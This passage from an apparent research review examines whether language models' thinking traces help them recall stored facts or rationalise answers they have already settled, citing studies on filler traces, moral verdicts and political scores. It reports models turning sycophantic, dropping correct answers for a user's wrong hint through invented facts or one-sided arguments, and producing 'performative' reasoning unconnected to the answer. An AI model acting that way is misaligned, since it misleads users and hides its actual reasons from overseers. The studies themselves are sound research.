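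With real thinking, the model scored 0.279 and 0.569 on slightly smaller versions of the two sets. On a single try, a meaningless trace therefore gave roughly three quarters of the benefit of thinking on one set and nearly nine tenths on the other. This weakens the case for reading the trace as an explanation of how the model found the answer.

The improvement could instead come from thinking mode itself, if Gemini's training contained more examples with thinking on than off. To control for this, the team used a trace that consisted only of "Let me think." It also runs in thinking mode and has no content, but it adds almost no computation. The long filler consistently beat it, so length helps by itself. The control doesn't rule out an additional effect of thinking mode, which the researchers suspect elsewhere in their results, so the rise from 0.206 to 0.262 may include both effects.

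One of their examples is the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model wrongly answers 2019 with thinking off and correctly answers 2018 with thinking on, although the trace only restates the question and plans a web search that the model can't run. The model also answers 2018 with the long filler, but it gives a wrong answer with the single phrase.

On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler increased with length up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined, and no length of filler matched real thinking.

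Early experiments with filler, on models from before reasoning training became common, found no benefit. Later researchers found one after training models specifically to use filler. Reasoning training may have taught models to use it without anyone intending this, in which case the training does improve recall. But Gemini differs from those older models in many other ways, and *Thinking to Recall* doesn't test a version of Gemini from before its reasoning training.

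### Related facts as a route to the answer

On these questions, Gemini's traces list candidate answers, describe searches or state facts about the subject, but rarely contain a derivation. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that stating these facts primes the model to recall the answer, much as thinking about a person's coworkers can help someone remember that person's name.

The researchers used another model to extract the facts from each trace, then deleted any that repeated the question or connected it to either the right answer or the answer the model had given. They gave the remaining facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash as context with thinking off. This short list recovered most of the pass@k gain from thinking. A context of the same length that only repeated a statement that it contained no facts did considerably worse. Results improved further when thinking was on and the list replaced the trace,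 matching full thinking on EntityQuestions with far fewer tokens.

For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, the model wrongly names Jitari Malla. It correctly names Birendra when given a list of the first nine kings, and names the seventh king when given the empty context. The example is imperfect because the list makes the tenth king easy to name.

The step that deleted facts allowed the right answer to stay in the list as long as nothing tied it to the question, so the model might sometimes have copied a name it had just seen. The team then ran a stricter version that removed every mention of the answer. The facts helped less, but the model still did clearly better with them than with an empty context. Priming is therefore real, though the size of the effect depends on what counts as giving the answer away.

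Filler accounts for most of the gain on a single try, and a few facts account for most of the gain in pass@k, so the two mechanisms must overlap. The model would probably recall some answers with either one.

### Invented facts in the trace

If recalling facts helps a model answer correctly, recalling false ones may make its answers less accurate. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check each fact in the 100 traces for every question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only true facts ended in the right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

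Much of this gap could reflect question difficulty, since a model that knows little about a subject will invent more and also answer worse. So the team compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. When they plotted accuracy after hallucinated traces against accuracy after clean ones, the fitted line had a slope of 0.84 on one set and 0.86 on the other, where 1 would mean no difference. Comparing traces within the same question removed most of the raw gap, but not all of it.

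Even this doesn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, because the team didn't insert false facts into clean traces, and a run that starts badly may produce both. Choosing only traces whose facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. So false facts in the trace explain only a small part of the errors that remain with thinking on.

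### Stored but hard to reach

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts a model has never stored from facts it has stored but can't produce. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

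To test whether a model has stored this, they show it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where Paterson's name should appear and have it continue. In a second version, they end the passage with a question. If the model gets either version right more than half the time with thinking off, they count the fact as stored, or "encoded" in their terms. To pass the harder test for knowing the fact, the model has to answer four questions without the passage, two asking for the bassist and two asking for the band, and get each one right more than half the time.

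Thirteen models answered each question eight times. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95–98% of the facts. The two models failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them with thinking off, and 11–12% with thinking on. In the strongest models, 10–20% of facts could be recalled only with thinking on.

Thinking helped most where direct recall was worst. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of Wikipedia pages with those from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all of both (94.5% and 99.5%). With thinking off, it could recall 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking added 20.1 points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones. GPT-5 did worse on reversed questions, such as naming the band from the bassist rather than the bassist from the band, and thinking shrank that gap from 9 points to 2. When the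 models had four options to choose from, reversed questions were generally no harder than the others, so the models could recognise answers that they couldn't produce.

The baseline may have included some thinking. The researchers, most of them at Google, report that they set the thinking budget to zero, but users of the public Gemini 3 Pro can't turn thinking off. They also told the models to give only the answer, but such instructions often fail. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested five models with thinking switched off. Strict instructions raised the share of open-ended replies containing only the answer from near zero to just 40% or so, and lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Any reasoning left in the baseline would make the measured benefit of thinking too small, so it wouldn't undermine the main result.

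### Was the belief there already?

The evidence is good that thinking helps models recall facts they have already stored. With thinking on, models trained to think recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they had apparently not stored. But the two studies don't necessarily show that the model held the right belief all along.

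Calderon and colleagues also considered whether thinking just makes answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by luck. If so, a model might get one answer in eight right where it had previously got none, but it shouldn't become more reliable. For most of the models trained to think, though, thinking also increased the number of questions they got right nearly every time. It is harder to rule out that models infer some answers instead of recalling them. A model may know enough about the Manchester music scene, for example, to work out where Oasis played their first show. Calderon and colleagues argue that recall is the simpler explanation for single-step facts, but accept that it isn't the only one. Inference would also fail for subjects that a model has barely encountered, since the model is likely to lack the related facts as well.

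Showing that a model believes a fact takes more than showing that it has stored it. The test for storage primes the model with a passage full of related facts, which is better material than the model could write for itself. It shows that the model can produce the name when given such a passage. By Schwitzgebel's standard, a believer would also have to give the answer consistently and rarely deny it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answers 2019 or 2018 to the same question depending on whether thinking is on. But people also fail to produce names that are on the tip of their tongue, and we still say that they know them. If that is the right comparison, we can fairly say that the model knew the fact, as long as "knew" doesn't imply that it would have acted on it.

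Turning thinking on can also make a model unable to recall some facts that it recalls with thinking off. This is awkward for the view that thinking reveals what the model really believes.

"Already" is also ambiguous. The facts must have been in the weights before the model wrote its trace. The model probably learned them in pre-training, because practice on mathematics problems is unlikely to teach it about Scottish bassists, but neither study ran the base models to check.

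The closest thing to a test of reasoning training comes from models that weren't trained to reason. When Calderon and colleagues prompted several sizes of Google's Gemma 3 to reason step by step, the models were more likely to get a fact right at least once but less likely to get it right nearly every time. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both measures. The benefit for reliability may therefore depend on reasoning training, although these models also differ from the trained ones in size, data and much else.

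Reasoning training doesn't seem to bring out everything a model can recall. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) added the words "think step-by-step" to questions for four models that already reason before they answer. The cue improved recall. GPT-OSS-20B gained 1.1 points on one set of trivia questions and 1.3 on another. The cue made no difference on mathematics, which Ma and Hewitt attribute to RLVR having already taught the models to reason well there. This pattern fits the elicitation view, because the models recall slightly more with the same weights when the prompt changes.

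### Errors that thinking leaves or adds

Models still make many factual errors with thinking on. In that mode, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only 28% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly on a single try. Some of the remaining errors are guesses that training may have encouraged.

Thinking can also make answers worse. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters in a text, Qwen3.6-27B did better with thinking off when the prompt included one worked example. Gemma 4 31B scored practically the same in both modes on four tasks it had nearly mastered.

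Average scores like these don't show how many answers change. A model could score 80% in both modes but get different questions right in each. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, counted the overlap. They had small Qwen3 models pick the better of two responses to a prompt, using pairs from a benchmark where the right choice is known. The table gives their results, apparently for the 4-billion-parameter model, since the accuracies match that model's.

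| Type of prompt | Right in both modes | Wrong in both | Right only with thinking off | Right only with thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.4% | 2.1% | 1.8% | 2.7% |
| Difficult chat | 56.3% | 17.3% | 4.0% | 22.5% |
| Safety | 81.5% | 9.6% | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Reasoning | 79.9% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 16.6% |

On difficult chat, thinking corrected more than half of the choices the model got wrong without it, and made about one in fifteen of its correct choices wrong. On ordinary chat, about as many choices became correct as became wrong. Sampling alone could produce changes that small, and the table doesn't compare two runs in the same mode. The reasoning row is approximate, because it implies an accuracy of 81.6% with thinking off, while the study reports 77.1% elsewhere.

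Most of these choices depend on working something out, so the table doesn't measure stored facts. It shows that thinking changes verdicts, which a trace added to a finished answer couldn't do. Thinking also made the verdicts harder to sway with irrelevant cues. When Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses, the 4-billion-parameter model kept its verdict 91% of the time with thinking on and 83% with it off. When they padded the worse response with extra words, the figures were 83% and 74%. There were exceptions, such as difficult chat, where telling the model who had supposedly written a response swayed it slightly more with thinking on.

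On safety prompts, a written list of criteria raised accuracy from 84% to 95%, while thinking raised it only to 88%. The model could apply the right standard when given one, but often didn't find it by reasoning.

### Impossible statistics

Thinking gives no such protection against numbers that look rigorous. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), a model reads a workplace chat in which four sources disagree about a figure, then gives its own estimate. In one version, three sources put a company's customer retention at around 82%. The fourth, an analyst who studied 2,400 accounts, says 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. That interval is impossibly narrow, because a sample of that size gives one of roughly 47% to 51%. Other versions, about advertising returns and the spread of a disease, each contain a different impossible statistic.

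They measured how far the model followed the analyst with the index

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c),

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other sources. An estimate of 55% in the example gives (55 − 82) / (49 − 82), or about 0.82. A model that ignored the analyst would score 0.

Four of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-32B, can run with thinking on or off. In both modes, each model's index with impossible statistics was within 0.03 of its index with valid ones, so thinking didn't help any of them tell the two apart. Thinking did affect how much a sound method with valid statistics raised the index over a bare claim. The increase was 0.24 with thinking on and 0.11 with it off for Qwen3-32B, 0.53 and 0.48 for Sonnet, 0.50 and 0.48 for Opus, and 0.33 and 0.35 for Haiku.

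The models' lack of knowledge explains only some of this. When Pradhan and Goley showed them the analyst's claim alone and asked for a statistical review, all four hybrids identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. They also usually caught the flaw in the disease example, but they rarely caught the one in the advertising example, which takes specialist knowledge to spot. The review prompt made them suspicious of valid claims too, so the result shows only that they can find the flaw when asked to look for one.

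In the chat with thinking on, the three Claude models questioned the impossible retention interval in only 15–29% of their traces. When they did question it, they still endorsed the analyst in about half to three quarters of cases. In one trace, Sonnet called the interval suspicious, decided to give the analyst significant weight anyway, and settled on 52–55%. In the recall studies, the trace helped the models use stored information in their answers, but here the relevant information often appeared in the trace without affecting the answer.

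Pradhan and Goley then gave the models a checklist of the kinds of error to look for. They describe the result as blanket scepticism, because trust in valid statistics fell too. That description seems too harsh for the two larger Claude models. Opus's index fell from 0.67 to 0.28 for impossible statistics and from 0.68 to 0.50 for valid ones, so the checklist helped it distinguish them. Sonnet's fell from 0.64 to 0.19 for impossible statistics and from 0.72 to 0.42 for valid ones. Sonnet's starting gap of 0.08 suggests that "within 0.03" slightly understates the difference. Haiku's index for impossible statistics hardly changed, and Qwen3-32B's rose for both kinds.

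The same study includes a small comparison of four successive versions of Olmo 3. The gap in the index between valid and impossible statistics was 0.02 after fine-tuning on examples, 0.02 after preference training, and 0.05 and 0.06 after the first and second rounds of RLVR. The gap between a suitable method and an unsuitable one was 0.44, 0.39, 0.53 and 0.61 at the same four stages. RLVR made the model more sensitive to whether a method fitted the task, but barely better at checking the numbers. All four versions wrote a trace before answering, so the comparison does not measure what the model learned when it was first trained to think.

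## Moral verdicts, reasons and agreement with the user

Most moral questions have no answer key, so researchers can't count how often thinking helps, as they can with factual questions. Instead, they check whether the answer changes when thinking is switched on. The verdict and the reasons given for it can change separately. On the overlay view, only the reasons should change, much as a model can reword a refusal and still refuse. Nearly all the evidence compares answers from the same weights with and without reasoning, so it measures the effect of the reasoning text and is only weak evidence about the effect of training.

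### Five models and 100 moral scenarios

The most direct test is Madur (2026), *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, which tested five models in two modes on 100 scenarios. They include 15 trolley problems, 25 cases about values such as loyalty and sanctity, and 10 policy dilemmas on subjects like gene editing. Another 20 scenarios present 10 cases in two wordings each, and the last 30 come from 10 cases in which only a person's background, such as nationality or income, changes between versions.

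The model fills in a form with a verdict, a yes or no on whether the act is permissible, a confidence rating, an ethical framework and a few sentences of reasoning. It picks the framework from six options: utilitarian (judging by outcomes), deontological (judging by duties and rights), virtue ethics, care ethics, contractualist and other. Because the verdict comes before the reasoning on the form, a model with thinking off has to commit to a verdict before it writes any argument. Each model answered every scenario three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority answers.

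| Model | Average thinking tokens | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

In every model, the framework changed more often than the verdict, and Madur concludes that reasoning relabels the rationale more often than it changes the verdict. The two kinds of change are hard to compare, however, which limits how far this result supports the overlay view.

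### Noise, and labels with more room to move

Some answers change between samples even when the thinking setting stays the same. Depending on the model and mode, the three samples taken in a single mode disagreed on the verdict in 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios and on the framework in 4 to 22. These figures can't simply be subtracted from those in the table, because they count any disagreement among three samples, while the table compares majority votes.

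Noise changes the majority verdict of three samples at most two-thirds as often as it breaks their unanimity, and usually less. Suppose that a model calls an act permissible with probability p each time it answers. The chance that three samples are not unanimous is 3p(1 − p). The chance that the majority says "permissible" is m = p²(3 − 2p), so two separate majority votes differ with probability 2m(1 − m). When the model is evenly split (p = 0.5), the samples disagree 75% of the time and the majorities differ 50% of the time. When p is 0.8, the samples disagree 48% of the time and the majorities differ 19% of the time.

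In the noisiest setting, where 7 verdicts varied, noise alone should change at most about 5 majority verdicts, or about 3 if p is typically 0.8. DeepSeek's 8 changes and Qwen's 9 are above that, GPT-5.5's 6 are borderline, and the single changes for Claude and Gemini could easily be chance. The same calculation for the framework labels, treating each scenario as a contest between two labels, gives up to about 15 changes from noise, or about 9 if p is typically 0.8. Most of the framework changes in the table fall within that range. Madur gives the noise only as a range across all ten combinations of model and mode, so subtracting each model's own noise would require reanalyzing the 2,963 responses, which are public.

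For three of the models, repeated samples also understate how close a verdict was. Madur ran Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen at a temperature of 0, which makes the software always pick the most likely token. A model that leans 51 to 49 towards a verdict would then give that verdict nearly every time. If thinking shifts that to 49 to 51, nearly every sample would give the opposite verdict, even though the model's leaning has hardly changed.

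A choice among six labels also has more room to change than a yes-or-no verdict, but the difference is limited because utilitarian and deontological together make up at least 75% of the labels. If GPT-5.5 picked labels at random in its usual proportions, its two modes would disagree about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for verdicts that split evenly. Its labels actually changed 16% as often as they would by chance and its verdicts 12% as often, so the gap between them nearly disappears. For DeepSeek, the figures are 33% and 16%, so labels still changed about twice as often as verdicts relative to chance.

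### Thirty-three tokens of thought

Claude and Gemini had 9 or 10 framework changes for each verdict change, by far the highest ratios. For these two models, the experiment also provides the least evidence about the effect of thinking. Claude had a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens but used 33 on average, roughly a sentence or two. Gemini's lowest setting is "minimal", so its thinking was never fully off, and Madur compared that setting with "low".

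For GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Qwen, whose reasoning can be turned fully off, frameworks changed 1.7 to 2.4 times as often as verdicts. The two models that reasoned longest also changed the most verdicts. With five models from five companies, that could easily be a coincidence, but a low rate of change may only show that a model reasoned very little.

Madur checked the framework labels by counting words such as "duty" or "greatest good" in the traces. For DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, the label matched the dominant vocabulary at least 90% of the time. For GPT-5.5 it matched in 58% of the traces that contained any of the words, and for Claude in 24%, although only 25 of Claude's 286 traces contained any. A match shows at most that the model describes its argument consistently. Freedman and Toni's experiments showed that a model's stated reason often isn't the one driving its choice, and Madur did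 not run a similar test on these labels.

After these corrections, it is plausible that reasons change more than verdicts for DeepSeek, but this is unproven for the other models. There is stronger evidence that thinking changes some verdicts, at least for DeepSeek and Qwen, and this second finding is the one that is hard to explain under the overlay view.

### Where the verdicts moved

Many of the scenarios are textbook cases on which a model's answers are unlikely to change. All five models would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five workers towards one, perhaps because they learned the usual answer from philosophy texts. When the only way to save the five is to push a stranger off a footbridge, four models refuse on deontological grounds, while Gemini approves on utilitarian ones.

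With thinking off, all five models agreed on 79 scenarios and split on 21, including the footbridge, flag desecration, consensual cannibalism and a race to build advanced AI. The table implies 25 changed verdicts across the five models, and Madur reports that only four of them were on the 79 agreed scenarios. The other 21 must have been on the disputed ones, where the models gave 105 verdicts in each mode. So although the overall rate was 1–9%, thinking changed about one verdict in five on disputed scenarios and one in a hundred on the rest. DeepSeek changed 7 of its 21 disputed verdicts and Qwen changed 8, while Gemini changed none.

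Thinking made no visible difference to how much the models agreed overall. Madur measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Alpha was 0.78 with thinking off and 0.79 with thinking on. On the disputed scenarios, it rose from 0.08 to 0.23, and the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. Agreement rose on 10 of these scenarios, fell on 4 and stayed the same on 7. The 95% interval for the rise in alpha runs from −0.05 to 0.36, so the true change could be zero, and Madur presents the effect as suggestive.

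Madur chose the disputed scenarios by their thinking-off answers, and some of those disputes will have been due to chance. A second run with thinking off would probably have produced more agreement on those 21 scenarios and less on the other 79, the same pattern that appeared with thinking on. A researcher could rule this out by choosing the disputed scenarios from one set of thinking-off samples and comparing the thinking-on answers with a second set. The same problem inflates the one-in-five figure somewhat.

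The remaining tests involve very few cases. When only the person's background changed, DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts in 3 of 10 cases with thinking off and 1 of 10 with it on. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from 2 inconsistent cases to 1 with thinking on. In one case with thinking off, DeepSeek allowed an unemployed parent to steal food for hungry children but not a middle-class professional who didn't want to pay. Many people would call that a sound distinction, not a bias. Rewording a scenario changed the verdict in at most 1 of 10 cases for any model, with thinking on or off, though Claude and DeepSeek did slightly worse with it on.

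### Political opinions

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave four sizes of Qwen3 the Political Compass Test with thinking on and off. The test uses 62 propositions to place the respondent on economic and social axes, each running from −10 to +10. The researchers used 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details, because small changes in these can move a model's score. In both modes, the model first wrote a free answer and then chose from four levels of agreement.

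Thinking moved the economic score 0.33 points to the left (95% interval 0.18 to 0.56). The social score moved by 0.20 points on average, but the interval included zero and Qwen3-8B moved in the opposite direction from the other sizes. The effect of thinking is small compared with that of changing the test's language, which often moved scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points in the team's larger multiple-choice experiment. The average effect of thinking also includes runs in which Qwen played assigned roles, such as a right-wing authoritarian, so it doesn't purely reflect a change in the model's own opinions.

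Scores also varied less across wordings with thinking on. The typical spread on the social axis was 56% of what it was with thinking off, and it shrank for every model and role. The elicitation view predicts more consistent answers. But Debevc and colleagues used the developer's recommended settings, which include a different temperature and token limit for each mode, and these settings could explain some of the drop in spread.

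The thinking-off answers may also have involved considerable reasoning, since the model wrote a reply before choosing. Compared with answers Qwen gave without writing anything first, its economic score in chat was 0.65 points further left with thinking off and 1.91 points further left with thinking on. Only 12 prompts per model matched exactly, and the 0.65-point shift could be zero. Even so, comparing thinking on with thinking off may be too narrow a test of how reasoning affects these opinions.

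### A hint from the user

Another way to test a model's view is to see whether the model keeps it when a user disagrees. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. On Schwitzgebel's account, a believer keeps giving the same answer unless contrary evidence turns up, and a user's bare opinion is usually weak evidence. If a model drops its answer as soon as someone suggests another, it probably wasn't very committed to that answer.

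Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested six models on about 3,100 questions with correct answers and another 3,100 without. The second group included everyday moral dilemmas and a survey of social attitudes in Thailand. They added a hint that favoured a wrong or different answer, presented as the opinion of either the user or a Stanford professor. They asked the models either to give only the answer or to think step by step first. The table shows how often models switched to the hinted answer on questions they had first answered correctly.

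| Model | User's hint, answer only | User's hint, step by step | Professor's hint, answer only | Professor's hint, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |

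Step-by-step reasoning made five of the models less sycophantic and Claude 3.5 Sonnet more so. Most of these are older models without reasoning training, so their results show the effect of a prompt rather than of training. The exception is o3-mini, which does hidden reasoning regardless of the prompt, so its two columns don't compare reasoning with no reasoning.

On questions without a correct answer, the benefit is less general. Feng and colleagues' counts imply that when the user hinted at an answer, step-by-step reasoning raised agreement from about 1% to 22% for Claude, from 32% to 46% for GPT-3.5 and from 14% to 21% for Gemma. Part of this increase could be an artefact, because the researchers use the model's direct answer without a hint as the reference. When there are only two options, the hint must favour the one the model didn't choose, so any answer that reasoning would have changed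 anyway counts as agreeing with the user. This explains less well why Claude switched on factual questions, because reasoning alone should seldom lead from the right answer to the particular wrong one in the hint.

A model with a low rate of sycophancy can still abandon its own view. When given a user's hint, Llama chose a third answer, neither its own nor the user's, 31% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 4% when it answered directly. Feng and colleagues see this as independent reasoning, but it is also a sign that the original answer wasn't very firm.

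When reasoning did end in the user's answer, it often contained a bad argument. On factual questions, the most common fault was that the text supported a different answer, or none, and then abruptly concluded in favour of the hint. Less often, the model got a calculation wrong or invented a fact that led to the hinted answer. On questions of opinion, it typically listed the advantages of the user's side and left out the drawbacks. Such arguments would be rationalisation only if the model had settled on its answer before writing them. Feng and colleagues' readings of three models' activations suggest that the models often leaned further towards the user as they wrote. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) also found that four reasoning models committed gradually to a user's wrong suggestion.

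### Uncertain answers are the easiest to sway

The largest comparison for current hybrid models is by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*. They gave three models 12,165 yes-or-no questions drawn from Chinese search queries, with thinking on and off. The models could answer only "Yes", "No" or "Uncertain", so they could not reason in the visible reply. In some prompts, the user also stated a belief about the answer.

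The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column is the difference between the two prompts that state a belief. This separates the effect of what the user believes from the effect of mentioning any belief.

| Model | Thinking | No belief stated | User is right | User is wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | off | 53.3 | 57.0 | 51.7 | 5.3 |
| | on | 61.3 | 71.0 | 56.1 | 14.9 |
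| DeepSeek-V3.2 | off | 51.5 | 48.1 | 47.4 | 0.7 |
| | on | 56.7 | 63.9 | 54.8 | 9.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | off | 44.3 | 52.7 | 42.1 | 10.6 |
| | on | 62.8 | 73.1 | 63.0 | 10.1 |

Thinking made Qwen and DeepSeek much more responsive to the user's belief and left Doubao about the same. In all three models, a user's wrong belief also increased wrong answers more with thinking on than with it off. The increases with thinking on and off were 12.1 and 6.2 points for Qwen, 7.0 and 1.1 for DeepSeek, and 10.0 and 9.1 for Doubao.

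Many of those extra errors came from questions on which the model had been uncertain. With thinking on, Qwen gave the user's wrong answer to 56.1% of the questions it had previously called uncertain, and Doubao did so for 39.8%. Thinking makes these models more willing to choose a side, often the user's. On a smaller set of 100 questions that Liu and colleagues ran ten times, the shift from uncertain to wrong was still far more common with thinking on than with it off for Qwen (40% against 8%) and Doubao (34% against 9%). For DeepSeek, the difference was within the noise.

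The results were different for answers that were already correct. Thinking made DeepSeek and Doubao more likely to keep a correct answer when the user stated a belief, but made Qwen less likely to. Feng and colleagues found something similar in older models, which followed a hint more often when their original answer had been wrong. So in most of these models, thinking seems to help the model keep an answer it has good grounds for, but helps little when it has no settled view.

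### Repeated pushback

*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) describes a harder test, in which the user keeps objecting. Qwen3-32B answered a question and then faced eight challenges, including doubts, appeals to experts and wrong suggestions. On general-knowledge questions, it switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 12.0% of cases with thinking on and 30.1% with it off. On harder questions from many academic fields, the rates were 17.5% and 37.1%. These rates count only the loss of right answers, so they are consistent with the idea that thinking protects well-grounded answers.

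The traces kept to the right option even more often than the answers did. In about half of the first switches with thinking on, the trace still supported the right option. For example, after a single "Are you sure?" about where tonsillar tissue is found, the trace again reached the correct option, C, but the model answered D. With thinking off, the model's written reasoning still supported the right option in only 13–15% of first switches. So on the general-knowledge questions, the reasoning stopped supporting the right option or reached no clear conclusion in about 6% of cases with thinking on and 26% with it off.

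This is the opposite of Madur's main finding, because here the reasons stayed the same while the verdict changed. Li and colleagues used another run of Qwen3-32B to identify each trace's conclusion, and GPT-4o agreed with it in 86% of the cases they rechecked. Just before Qwen wrote the wrong letter, it gave the right one an average probability of 82%. At that probability it should usually write the right letter, so their measurement may not capture the exact point at which the answer goes wrong.

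In other models, the wrong answer does seem to follow from the reasoning. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models that reason about images, with thinking on. The researchers applied five kinds of pressure, each in a single message, on questions the models had first answered correctly. The models adopted the user's wrong answer between 17% (Gemini 3 Flash) and 60% (Mistral Small 4) of the time. When the researchers replaced the reasoning produced under pressure with the model's own earlier reasoning, 79.2% of the sycophantic answers on a set of visual mathematics problems became correct again. The earlier reasoning led to the right answer, so the model may partly have been copying that answer. Even so, the result shows that a model under pressure usually follows the reasoning in its context.

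The length of the reply may explain some of the difference between modes. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, kept thinking off and told Qwen3-4B that its answer didn't seem right, then allowed it either 96 or 1,024 tokens to respond. With the short limit, the model abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With the long limit, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. The net effect on accuracy is

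Δ = (1 − a)c − ak,

where a is the accuracy before the challenge, c is the share of wrong answers corrected and k is the share of right answers abandoned. With a at 0.66, the long limit gives 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, a gain of 5.7 points, while the short limit produced a loss of 1.3. A researcher who counted only the abandoned answers would conclude that more room to reason made the model worse. The same challenge can expose a weak commitment or prompt a useful second look, so studies of sycophancy need to report both rates.

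Lee also found that OLMo-2 7B, an instruction-following model without a separate thinking mode, opened 80% of its longer replies by conceding to the user but abandoned only 20% of its right answers. A concession is therefore a poor sign that a model has changed its view.

There is much less evidence on whether reasoning training makes models more or less sycophantic. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that pressure increased agreement with false claims by 11.3 points in reasoning models and 11.0 points in non-reasoning ones. Most of those models differ in far more than reasoning training. The closest pair is DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which were built from the same pre-trained model. Under pressure to agree with false claims, R1's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 56.0% and V3's from 51.5% to 44.5%. Reasoning training may have made R1 more accurate,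 but R1 lost nearly as much accuracy under pressure as V3 did.

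## Whether the answer is settled before the reasoning

A thinking trace is rationalisation if the model had settled on its answer before writing the trace, even if the reasons given are sound. It is deliberation if it helps to produce the answer, so that different content could have led to a different answer. One trace can contain both, for example when a model reasons its way to an answer and then keeps writing in support of it.

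Most experiments on this question examine a single trained model at different points in its own reasoning traces. They are a finer-grained version of the mode comparison because they vary only how much of the trace comes before the answer. Only two of the studies below compare models with different training.

### Three tests of commitment

For the probe test, researchers record a model's activations over many finished reasoning traces and train a probe to predict each trace's final answer from the activations in its opening part. Boppana and colleagues cut the training traces at random lengths so that the probe would work at any point. On a new trace, the probe gives a probability for each possible answer after every step, without affecting the model.

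Forced answering means cutting off the reasoning trace and making the model answer immediately, which requires no extra training. Repeating this at different points in the trace and measuring the probability of each option shows how the answer develops. But the interruption can distort the result. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell at the end of its traces. About 27% of those traces contained a formatting command for boxed answers, which pushed the forced answer towards option A.

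*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) cut traces at every tenth of their length, sampled 16 continuations from each cut, and measured commitment as the share of continuations that ended in the original answer. Commitment built up over much of the reasoning, with a jump where the model first tried out part of a solution. Nine cuts with 16 continuations each make 144 runs per trace, so this test soon takes too much compute for the largest models.

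Researchers also disagree about where to place the commitment point. *Drop the Act* (2026) places it where a forced answer is first correct and treats every later step as performance. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, places it where the forced answer becomes correct and stays correct. Suppose the right answer is B and a model's forced answers along a trace are B, C, C, B and B. Under the first definition, the model committed at the start and the rest was performance, while under the second it committed at the fourth point, after changing its answer twice.

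### Recall questions and hard science questions

Boppana and colleagues applied the first two tests to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read each partial trace and report whether the text had settled on an answer.

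On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, long before Gemini could find it in the text. On a question about what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began, and that confidence did not change. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

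To measure this, they compared how fast each method's accuracy rises along the trace. The gap between the slopes is large if the probe is accurate from the start while Gemini's accuracy climbs, and close to zero if both climb together.

| Model and test | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
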